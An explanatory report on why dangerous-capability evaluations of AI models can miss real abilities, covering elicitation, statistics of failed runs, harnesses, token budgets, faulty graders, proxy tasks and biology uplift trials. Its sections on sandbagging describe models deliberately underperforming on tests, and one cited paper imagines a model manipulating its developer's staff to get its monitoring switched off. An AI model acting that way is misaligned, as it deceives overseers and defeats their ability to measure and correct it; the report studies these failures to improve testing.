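First, the evaluators must have been rigorous enough. For the most demanding scenarios, this means repeatedly improving the prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning until the failures no longer come from avoidable mistakes and extra work brings little improvement. The evidence for this includes records of the process, independent reviews of the transcripts, and monitoring of public leaderboards for new techniques. The claim of rigor could still fail if people who discover a better technique keep it secret, or if a state has a private collection of software weaknesses that would make better training data than the evaluators have. In both cases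 the suggested remedy is a lower, more cautious pass mark, so that even with some unexpected improvement the model would still fall short of real danger.

The second claim is that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The main evidence is again fine-tuning. A model could evade fine-tuning only after a sudden jump in capability, so such a jump would undermine this evidence. Steady progress from one model in a family to the next is some evidence that no jump has happened.

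Goemans and colleagues accept less thorough elicitation for less skilled attackers, on the grounds that a data analyst with $1,000 won't build elaborate scaffolding. However, the analyst could download scaffolding built by someone more skilled. Watching the leaderboards helps with this if the evaluators test what they find there.

Goemans and colleagues list several defeaters without answering them, and expect a full safety case to deal with each. They also assume some side claims without evidence, including the claim that lack of rigour and sandbagging are the only important sources of under-elicitation. That claim leaves out bad luck over a handful of runs, unless "rigour" includes doing enough runs. The template is still useful because it lets critics point to the exact claim they reject, which they couldn't do if they read only that a model "scored below the apprentice level".

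### How far a failure should move an estimate

Each claim in the template is either supported or not, but Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that real developers would be more confident in some claims than in others, and suggest attaching probabilities. If the six parts were independent and each 95% likely to be true, the probability that all six hold would be $0.95^6$, or about 74%. The probability that the model is unable is a different figure, because a model may well be unable even if the test was bad. It also depends on how likely the model was to have the ability in the first place.

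Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the test, that the model has the dangerous ability. Let $m$ be the miss rate, the probability that a model with the ability fails the test anyway. Assume for now that a model without the ability never passes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a model is able although it failed:

$$P(\text{able}\mid\text{fail})=\frac{\pi m}{\pi m+(1-\pi)}$$

Under an invented prior of 30%, 300 of every 1,000 models have the ability. If the miss rate is 10%, 30 of those 300 fail the test, along with the 700 models that lack the ability. So 30 of the 730 failures, or 4%, come from models that could do the harm. That share rises to 18% with a miss rate of 50%, and to 28% with a miss rate of 90%. At a 90% miss rate, evaluators learn almost nothing from a failure, since they would have estimated 30% without running the test.

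The miss rate covers every way a capable model can fail a test: a threat nobody thought of, a proxy task that isn't needed to cause the harm, a poor setup, a model that didn't try, or bad luck. A developer with no evidence on one of these doesn't know its miss rate, even if its evidence on the other four is excellent. The best direct evidence of the miss rate comes from cases where a better setup later revealed an ability that an earlier test had missed.

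The prior matters as well. If several comparable models have already passed the test, 80% may be a more reasonable prior than 30%. Failing a test with a 10% miss rate would then still leave a 29% chance that the model is able, which is higher than the chance left by the nearly useless test above.

A second failed test lowers the probability that a model has a capability only if the test could detect the capability in models that the first test missed. If that probability starts at 30% and each test misses half of the models that have the capability, the first failure lowers it to about 18%. A second failure lowers it to about 10% if the two tests miss models for unrelated reasons. If both tests miss the same models, perhaps because they use the same weak scaffolding, it stays at about 18%. A developer's report can therefore list twenty failed tests that share a weakness and provide little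 more evidence than one.

Failure is slightly weaker evidence of inability if unable models sometimes pass. If one unable model in ten passes because of a leak or a faulty grader, fewer unable models fail, and the share of failing models that are actually able rises from 18% to 19%.

### How many runs are enough

Of the ways in which an able model can fail, bad luck is the only one that evaluators can deal with by repeating the same test. Suppose a model succeeds at each run with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then fails all $n$ runs with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the rate at which such a string of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

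$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model fails ten out of ten runs, the upper limit on its success rate is 26%. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones. Even if it had failed them all, it could still have been capable of finishing the attack a quarter of the time. The limit falls to 3% if a model fails a hundred out of a hundred runs.

An attacker who makes 100 tries with a model at the 3% limit has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At that limit, the model has only a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row, whether evaluators or an attacker are using it. To be 95% confident that an attacker's chance of at least one success is below 5%, evaluators need about 58 failed runs for every try the attacker can make. For an attacker with 100 tries, that is about 5,800 runs without a success.

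*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) gives a numerical example of how strict a standard might be. The concern is a model that manipulates staff at the company that built it, perhaps to get its monitoring switched off. The paper suggests that a developer could claim inability if it were 99% confident that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each test task. If the model never succeeds, reaching that confidence takes 4,603 runs per task, and realistic tests of manipulation need a human participant in every run. A model that met this standard could still have a success rate just under 0.1%, which would give it about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 conversations with employees.

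Evaluators can study rare successes with less testing, but the methods for doing so bring back some of the other premises. Balesni and colleagues suggest dividing a task that is too hard for the model into smaller steps and estimating its chances from those. If a model manages each of five steps half the time, multiplying gives about 3% for the whole task, and evaluators can measure a rate of one half with far fewer runs. The multiplication is right only if success at one step doesn't affect the chances at the next and the model has to take those five steps. Dassanayake and colleagues describe an indirect argument, in which evaluators show that the model lacks a skill that manipulation requires, such as planning over the long term or understanding what other people believe. They regard this as generally weaker than testing manipulation itself, because it also assumes that the list of skills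 covers every way the model could manipulate someone. Evaluators also need to set the pass marks carefully, since strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. A model that plans poorly but understands people well might still manipulate someone in a short conversation.

These limits apply only to the test setup that the evaluators used. A hundred failures cap $p(s_0)$ at 3% but do not cap $C_S$, the model's success rate in the best setup. A developer with money for 5,800 runs would usually do better to spend much of it trying different setups.

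### When the tests get sparse

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which the miss rate depends on how far the AI system has gone past the threshold. The miss rate used so far is a single number, which treats every able model as equally easy to detect.

They put danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples. A system has a true level $y_t$, which nobody can see, and it fails every test for a higher level. For the levels up to $y_t$, the tests have a sensitivity $r(y)$, which is the rate at which they detect ability at that level. The evaluators' estimate $\hat{y}$ is the highest level at which they detect anything, so it can be too low but never too high. The chance that the estimate comes out no higher than some level $y$ is

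$$P(\hat{y}\le y)=\exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

If $y$ is the threshold $y^*$ and the sensitivity is a constant $k$, the miss rate is $e^{-k(y_t-y^*)}$. This rate falls as the system moves beyond the threshold, because each further level gives the evaluators another chance to notice.

In one of their illustrations, the threshold is at level 5 and the chance of missing a system at level 10 is just under 10%. A sensitivity of 0.5 reproduces this figure, but it also gives a 61% chance of missing a system at level 6. With the 30% prior, Bayes' rule then gives a 3% chance that a system that fails is able if an able system would be at level 10, and a 21% chance if it would be at level 6. So a failed test is good evidence that a model isn't far above the threshold, but poor evidence that it isn't slightly above it. This is a reason to set the threshold well below the level at which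 real harm begins, which is the margin of safety that Clymer and colleagues recommend.

In the model, if sensitivity $k$ is constant and the system is well up the scale, the evaluators' estimate is on average about $1/k$ below the true level. At a sensitivity of 0.5 that is two levels, so a system at level 6 would on average appear to be at about level 4, safely below the threshold. Tests four times as sensitive would reduce the gap to half a level.

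Bova and colleagues then suppose that evaluators run out of money for harder tests, and sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. Although the tests around the threshold are as good as before, the chance of missing the system at level 10 rises from just under 0.1 to 0.4. If the threshold itself is in the range where tests are sparse, the chance of a miss is over 80%. In this model, the harder tests beyond the threshold account for much of the chance of catching a system that has already crossed it, but developers are tempted to concentrate on tests near the threshold because the decision depends on whether a system has crossed it.

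The numbers are only illustrations. Bova and colleagues found it hard to work out test sensitivity from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation. They also assume that there are no false passes and that one scale can rank all dangers, although models can solve some hard tasks and fail easier ones. Their formula treats a miss at one level as unrelated to a miss at the next, so adding tests always improves the calculated odds of detection. But if evaluators use the same poor prompt throughout, or the model refuses every task, they can add tests at every level without lowering the miss rate.

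## How often do tests miss abilities that a model has?

Missed abilities are hard to count because a failed test looks the same whether the model lacks the ability or the test missed it. Researchers usually discover a miss only when someone retests the same model with a better method and it succeeds. Nobody can calculate an overall miss rate from these known cases, but they do show how large the error can be and where it comes from. Two kinds of study reveal more: audits in which people check failed tasks by hand, and experiments in which researchers hide an ability in a model and see whether testers find it.

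Much of the evidence comes from puzzle games, mathematics and programming. Tests for dangerous skills use the same kinds of software, budgets and graders, so the same causes of error apply, though the size of the error may differ.

### The same model on the same day

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games. The model must work out the rules and the goal by playing, without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the difference between the two scores came from the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game and carries out its moves.

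Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down from one move to the next. Under the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, it also keeps its private reasoning. When the history grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. A model playing Make-me-say under the Standard harness would not remember why it had just raised a topic unless it had written the reason in its notes.

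ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a developer had set a threshold of 90%, every result in the middle column would have failed and every result in the right-hand column would have passed. Spending more didn't help either, since the best Standard run cost $26,098, more than the $18,817 spent on the 99.9% run.

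OpenAI had found the problem two months earlier with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. The harness had also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion. Even with both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

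ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, which makes scores comparable by giving every company's model the same plain interface, but it is a bad choice for measuring the most a model can do. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, so the model had less help in the test than it has when ordinary customers use it. An evaluator can avoid this kind of miss by testing the model with the product's settings.

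Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate the gap between models. Press reports compared Astra's score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did the same. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra still did far better, but the change of harness accounted for more than a third of the apparent gap.

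### Tools, tries and a missing sentence

An older case involves hacking, a skill that is dangerous in itself. In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models, and concluded that models at the time were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence. One group of tests covered buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. The model received the whole source code and had to reply immediately with an input that would exploit the flaw, without writing out any reasoning.

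Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, judged this unrealistically difficult, because people who look for software flaws form a guess, test it and try again. They built Naptime, a system that lets a model reason at length, browse the code, run short scripts, watch the program in a debugger and check whether its answer works. They ran both versions of the test. The scores below are averages between 0 and 1, with half marks for some partial solutions. Runs with several tries count only the best one.

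| Model | Original prompt, 1 try | Original prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Meta's paper had given GPT-4 Turbo a score of 0.05, and Naptime raised it to 1.00 within ten tries. Most of that rise came from giving the model tools and room to reason, and the rest came from the extra tries. With a single try, Naptime raised the score from 0.02 to 0.71. Twenty tries at the original prompt reached only 0.20, and every solution was partial, so Glazunov and Brand expected that approach to level off at around 0.5.

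Gemini 1.5 Flash is a more worrying case for evaluators. It scored 0.01 with Naptime and one try, 0.01 with the original prompt and twenty tries, and 0.26 with Naptime and twenty tries. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that the model had not been told that the program contained a vulnerability to find and exploit. They added this to the prompt, and the score rose as high as 0.72. Someone who tested Naptime's tools and the extra tries separately would have concluded that neither helped. Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators can stop improving their elicitation when further work brings little improvement, but here an evaluator could have tried two changes in a row, gained almost nothing from either, and stopped, even though the model could score 0.72.

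GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly gained from Naptime. Glazunov and Brand suspect that smaller models struggle to chain the tools together, but they also expect that the missing sentence would have helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its low score is still ambiguous.

### More attempts

Two testers can get very different results from the same model. In 2025 Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks built by METR. METR had already measured a score of 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic wrote that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap arose because Anthropic's tests missed abilities the model had.

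Such scores can change with the number of attempts a model gets. Anthropic once planned to give its models ten tries at AI research tasks but later gave them one. Google DeepMind also began with one try and reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research. It later recalculated the same model's score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. As a rough comparison, something that works 15% of the time has a 73% chance of working at least once in eight independent tries.

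Counting the best of several attempts is fair only if the user could tell which one was best. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can sort scattered information into a hierarchy, ran GPT-5.6 Terra three times on each task. Combining the runs by majority vote raised the average score by half a point, well within the noise, while using the answer key to choose the best run raised it by 4.5 points. In many kinds of attack on a computer, the attacker can usually tell which attempt succeeded, since an exploit either works or doesn't. But a person with three conflicting laboratory protocols and no way to try them can't tell which is best, so the single-attempt score may be more accurate for that person.

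### Larger budgets

Evaluators also cap how many tokens a model can read and write in each attempt. This mattered little for older models, which lost track of what they were doing after a while, so longer runs mostly added expense. That began to change with the models of November 2025, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with the security company Irregular. Recent models could make good use of token limits 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

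AISI found that every doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. If $B$ is the budget in tokens, the success rate over the range it tested is about

$$s(B)\approx a+b\log_2 B .$$

To show how this could affect a judgement of risk, AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two points, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If each further doubling added the same amount, the model would reach 50% after almost four more, at about 650 million tokens.

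An attacker can afford to spend more per run than an evaluator can. AISI paid about $10 on average, and never more than $60, for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens. Someone who wants to break into one system can easily afford thirteen times that. For an evaluator who runs 71 tasks five times each, as AISI has done, the same increase would raise the bill from about $3,500 to about $46,000, and the evaluator would have to pay it again for the next model.

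Tests with a tight token limit are most likely to miss abilities on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so under a limit of 20 million, Mythos Preview would have failed all ten of its attempts.

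Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best current models' estimated 80% time horizon on AISI's hacking tasks about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to about 14. The higher figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's collection takes an expert about 12 hours. For one recent model whose horizon fell well inside the range of the tasks, the same change increased it about sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

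Newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones do, so the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper when AISI measures it at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A developer that keeps the same budget may therefore miss more abilities with each new model, even if the budget was adequate when it was chosen.

To see whether this holds outside hacking, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested six models on five other sets of tasks, with ten to a thousand times the usual computing budget. Each model attempted every task five times, could keep revising its answer, and could use summaries to continue past the limit on how much text it can hold at once. Scores in advanced mathematics, command-line work and a very hard academic exam kept rising well past the usual budgets. On HealthBench, which marks medical answers against doctors' criteria, every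 model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

In half of those runs, the software showed the model whether each answer was correct. This helped most on the academic exam and on one set of programming tasks. Attackers normally get this kind of feedback when hacking, but someone with a hard chemistry question usually has no one to check their answer. Evaluators who allow it should ask whether the people they are worried about would have it too.

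It is uncertain how far larger token budgets can keep raising scores. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that they improved throughout, though more slowly towards the end. It rated their solutions on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On this scale, making fresh attempts and keeping the best one adds 400 points for each tenfold increase in budget. At the largest budgets, all four systems gained less than that by continuing an existing attempt, so an evaluator with a large budget may do better to divide some of it among fresh attempts. AISI expects that scores on its simulated networks would keep rising beyond 100 million tokens, whereas METR's results suggest that some software tasks stop benefiting much earlier.

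If a model's score is still rising at the limit of the test, the score understates the model's ability. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because a time limit, a cap on the number of steps or poor handling of the conversation history can flatten it even when the model is capable of more. For example, a memory problem kept GPT-6 Astra's scores under the Standard harness at or below 62.7% at every level of effort.

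### Correct work marked wrong

A model can also do the task correctly and still fail because the grader is wrong. The best count of such errors comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. The model has to change a program's code, and automatic tests check whether the change is right. In 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

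The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). These faults made the problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for a highly skilled model or person. In 49 of the 138 problems (35.5%), the tests were so strict that they rejected correct solutions. Such a test might, for example, require a function name that isn't in the description.

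OpenAI picked the 138 problems because its model had trouble with them, so they are not a fair sample of the whole set. They are still the right ones to look at when interpreting failures. The 82 faulty problems are only 16% of all 500, but they are 59% of those that a strong model did not reliably solve.

The share of a model's failures caused by flaws in the test tends to grow as models improve. Suppose that 50 of 500 problems are impossible to pass and the other 450 are sound. A model that solves half of the sound problems fails 275 problems, 18% of them because of the test. A model that solves 90% of the sound problems fails only 95, 53% of them because of the test. A faulty grader therefore hides the most ability in the strongest models, whose failures developers most need to interpret.

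Grading errors also occur in security tests. In some of CyberSecEval 2's tasks, the model must crash a program by corrupting its memory. Such corruption doesn't always cause a visible crash, so Glazunov and Brand added a standard tool that detects it reliably. This raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-try score from 0.16 to 0.32 with no change to its prompt. They also found a shortcut that inflated scores by letting models crash some programs too easily. With the shortcut removed, the tool still raised the score from 0.12 to 0.26.

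Human review can remove most of these faults, but it is slow and rarely complete. SWE-bench Verified was itself produced by a review meant to remove bad problems from an earlier version. Its intended successor, SWE-bench Pro, has similar faults. NeuronFeed reports that a later OpenAI audit found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks. SWE-bench Pro was also used in the experiment on larger budgets, so some of the levelling-off there may have come from problems that no amount of computing could solve. A quicker precaution is to read a sample of failed attempts before concluding anything from them.

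### Abilities hidden on purpose

The errors described so far come from the evaluators. A model could also cause a test to miss an ability by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, and retesting might not expose this if the model underperformed again. To find out whether testers could overcome sandbagging, researchers have built models with a hidden ability that the researchers know about.

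In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used models that do well at a task only when the prompt contains a password. The model's performance with the password shows its real ability. The researchers then tried to elicit that ability without the password, by further training, and measured how much of it they recovered. Evaluators can't measure this with an ordinary model because they don't know its real ability.

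Training on good demonstrations worked well for recovering hidden abilities. When the answers were long, as in mathematics and programming, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from one area often unlocked abilities in others, including some locked with a different password. In a small-scale check, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked later, but training recovered their abilities too.

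Training on poor demonstrations recovered less of the ability, and adding more of them didn't make up for their quality. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a test of Claude 3 in which Anthropic trained the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, then looked for weapons-related and hacking skills. If a model is better than anyone available to demonstrate the task, the evaluators may have no good examples to train it on. They can instead reward the model for its successes, but how well this worked depended on how well the locked model did at the start. It recovered most of the ability in programming, but failed in mathematics when the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

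These conditions were favorable because the researchers knew there was something to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they underperformed on purpose in certain tests. The team also gave some of the five harmless quirks as distractions. A second team had 160 hours of working time to decide which models were sandbagging, without training them. It judged one of the five correctly.

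The testers suspected all three honest models and were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. They had relied mainly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts. Prompts that should have made no difference sometimes raised honest models' scores more than the sandbaggers', so a sudden improvement was weak evidence of sandbagging. The testers suspected one honest model only because it was weaker than they expected. A method that measured signs of deception in the models' internal activity pointed to Cedar, but it also raised false alarms, and the team did not trust it enough to rely on it.

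The testers then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They trained Cedar on one correct demonstration per test, saw its scores jump, and identified it as a sandbagger. They still got only two of the five right, partly because they ran out of time. Nobody had trained the other sandbagger, Oak, on the hacking puzzles on which it underperformed. When researchers did after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

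Oak was hiding only 13 points of ability, so the demonstration must also have taught it something new. Honest models improved with training too, by 10 points in one case. This makes it harder to prove that a model was sandbagging, but it matters less to an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous the model could become if someone trained it. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for that purpose, using the task being tested. Training on other tasks did not expose Oak, which underperformed only on some tasks, and training the models not to refuse requests recovered none of the hidden ability in either sandbagging model.

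In each round the testers caught one sandbagger and missed the other. The observed miss rate is one in two, but with only two sandbaggers per round, the exact 95% interval runs from about 1% to 99%, and Taylor and colleagues decline to give a detection rate. Neither experiment measures how often models sandbag of their own accord. A model that decides to underperform through its own reasoning might be easier to catch, because evaluators could read that reasoning, or harder, because it might adapt to their attempts to train it.

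### Which misses better testing can remove

Poor settings and faulty graders are the easiest causes to deal with, because the remedies are known and evaluators can confirm that they worked. Remedies include using the product's own settings, giving the model the tools a person would have and checking failed attempts by hand. Evaluators can't check for a technique that nobody has thought of yet, and the history of Naptime suggests some caution about declaring a setup complete. Meta's testers had no higher score from a better setup to compare with, so they couldn't tell from the results that theirs was missing something.

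AISI is trying to define the smallest budget that is still informative by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as the limit rises. This would reduce misses but not eliminate them, because each further step takes twice the budget of the last. AISI is also trying to predict performance at large budgets from runs with smaller ones, which would help if the pattern holds across models.

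Sandbagging is the cause with the least evidence. In the auditing game, training on the task itself recovered the hidden ability from every sandbagging model. But if a task is long or very difficult, evaluators may not have a good demonstration to train the model on, or the time to prepare one.

Developers could still estimate their own miss rate by giving their testers models with hidden abilities and counting how many of those abilities the testers recover. The calculation is the same as for a run of failed attempts. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 10%, the testers would have to recover 29 hidden abilities out of 29. The estimate would cover only abilities that resemble the planted ones, but it would rest on more cases than the auditing game's main round, which had only two sandbagging models to find.

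## Does failing a proxy task limit the real-world risk?

Even if the testers have missed nothing and the model cannot do the proxy task, it might still be able to cause the harm, because that is a different task. In Make-me-say, the model has to get someone to say a word they have no reason to hold back, whereas a model trying to get people's money has to persuade people who are careful with it.

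### Two directions of inference

A proxy task is sufficient for a harmful ability if every model that can do the task has the ability. It is necessary if every model that has the ability can do the task. With $T$ for "can do the proxy task" and $H$ for "has the harmful ability":

$$\text{sufficient: } T \Rightarrow H \qquad\qquad \text{necessary: } H \Rightarrow T$$

A model that passes a sufficient task has the ability. A model that fails a necessary task lacks it, because any model with the ability would pass. A model that fails a task that is only sufficient, or passes one that is only necessary, may or may not have the ability.

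Here are three possible proxies for the ability to defraud people in written conversation:

| Proxy task | Sufficient? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a clear, polite message | No. Most people who can do this could not defraud anyone. | Yes, or nearly |
| Win half its games of Make-me-say | No. Saying a word costs the partner nothing. | No. A model could frighten people into paying. |
| Talk volunteers out of their own money after warning them about the scam | Yes, or nearly | No. A model could fail here and still defraud people who had no warning. |

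The ability to do small components of a harm tends to be necessary for causing it, and the ability to do tasks harder than the harm tends to be sufficient. A task that is both necessary and sufficient would have to require exactly the same abilities as the harm. The surest way to get such a task is to use the harm itself, which evaluators are trying to avoid. Small components are also less useful in practice because current models can already do most of them. For example, failing to write a polite message would be excellent evidence that a model can't commit fraud, but all leading models can write one.

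Goemans and colleagues describe proxy tasks as tasks where performance correlates with the dangerous ability, but they count a proxy as adequate only if failing it implies that the threat is not a concern. Correlation is a much weaker condition. For example, height correlates with skill at basketball, but some short people play very well.

A model that fails a proxy task may also be able to cause the same harm in another way. A model that fails at conversation might still defraud people with forged invoices, although weak models tend to be weak at both. Goemans and colleagues give an example from hacking, where a model may be of little help to someone who chats with it, but an attacker with technical skills could build an agent around it that does better. A test with human users therefore needs to be paired with an automated test.

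People often defend the inference by assuming that the proxy is easier than the real step, so a model that fails the proxy will also fail the real step. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, seem to rely on this assumption when they write that poor scores on biology question sets are a good sign of minimal added risk, while good scores are highly ambiguous. Question sets leave out much of what makes laboratory work hard, but they can also add difficulties. ProtocolQA requires the model to find errors that the designers planted in published laboratory protocols, whereas an attacker could look up the correct protocol. The Virology Capabilities Test requires the model to select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect one, which is harder for models than answering in their own words. A model could do badly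 on both and still help someone doing laboratory work.

### Biology tests and bioweapons

Ho and Berg, of the research institute Epoch AI, reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biology tests by June 2025. Four had published nothing showing whether they had run any. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models already scored close to the maximum on most of the public ones.

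The companies said so little about their other tests that outsiders could not tell what those tests measured. In one trial, for example, Anthropic set its threshold for significant added risk at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%, and Ho and Berg could not find out whether the scale went that high.

The tests also did little to address the strongest reasons for doubting that a language model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Laboratory work takes manual skill, which people learn by doing, and equipment that is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate both obstacles, since virologists don't single out manual skill as the main barrier, and many people already have access to a laboratory.

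Ho and Berg conclude that the tests are not strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to build such weapons, but that they don't justify dismissing the possibility either. The reason for both conclusions is that a high score on a test far from the real task doesn't prove danger, and a low score wouldn't prove safety. They recommend trials in a physical laboratory, but warn that a trial that supplies the equipment may overestimate what a model adds, and one that lasts only a few weeks may underestimate it.

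### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Such a trial was under way within weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which measured uplift, or how much better people do with a model than without it. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet with all language models blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

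The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. They had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus not known to cause disease. Together, these tasks resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

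Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three tasks (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues report no significant difference.

Results for the models looked somewhat better on the individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. These steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones.

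After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pools the results of all the tasks. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a "typical" task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 even though the observed ratio was below one, because the estimate also depends on results from the tasks that more people completed.

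### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Only nine participants succeeded, so one person's result can change the ratio substantially. If one of the five successes in the internet-only group had been in the other group, the ratio would have been 1.23 rather than 0.79.

If 6.6% is the true completion rate with the internet alone, the interval around 0.79 is compatible with language models raising that rate to about 17% or lowering it to under 2%. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language model group would finish, a ratio of 2.15. That ratio lies inside the interval, so the trial did not rule out a relative effect of the size it was designed to find.

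The trial's own power calculation also shows that it could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of finding a significant result. If they had tripled the odds, the chance would have been about 75%.

The trial is evidence against the most alarming predictions for mid-2025 models. A fivefold increase in success is well outside the intervals for both the core tasks and a typical task, and anything above about a 2.6-fold increase is unlikely. But these results are averages over novices like those in the trial. They don't exclude a large effect on a few people, and a few people may be all that matter for this kind of harm. The ratio of success rates also has little room to grow when many people succeed unaided. In cell culture, it could not have exceeded 1.8, because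 55.3% of the internet group succeeded.

A trial can find no uplift because the tasks were too hard or too easy. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an earlier laboratory pilot with eight people and basic protocols, in which nearly everyone did well, including those with only internet access. Anthropic saw no uplift and sensibly concluded that the pilot was not strong evidence either way.

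*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends an equivalence test as a better way to support a claim of no uplift. Before the trial, the developer names the largest effect it would accept, and it claims safety only if the results show that the true effect is smaller. Hong's trial would support a claim that uplift on the core tasks was below fivefold, but not below twofold. The developer has to set the limit before seeing the data, because otherwise it could pick any number above the trial's interval. The paper also lists earlier trials, including one in which people who planned with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as people with only the internet, a result that was also "not significant".

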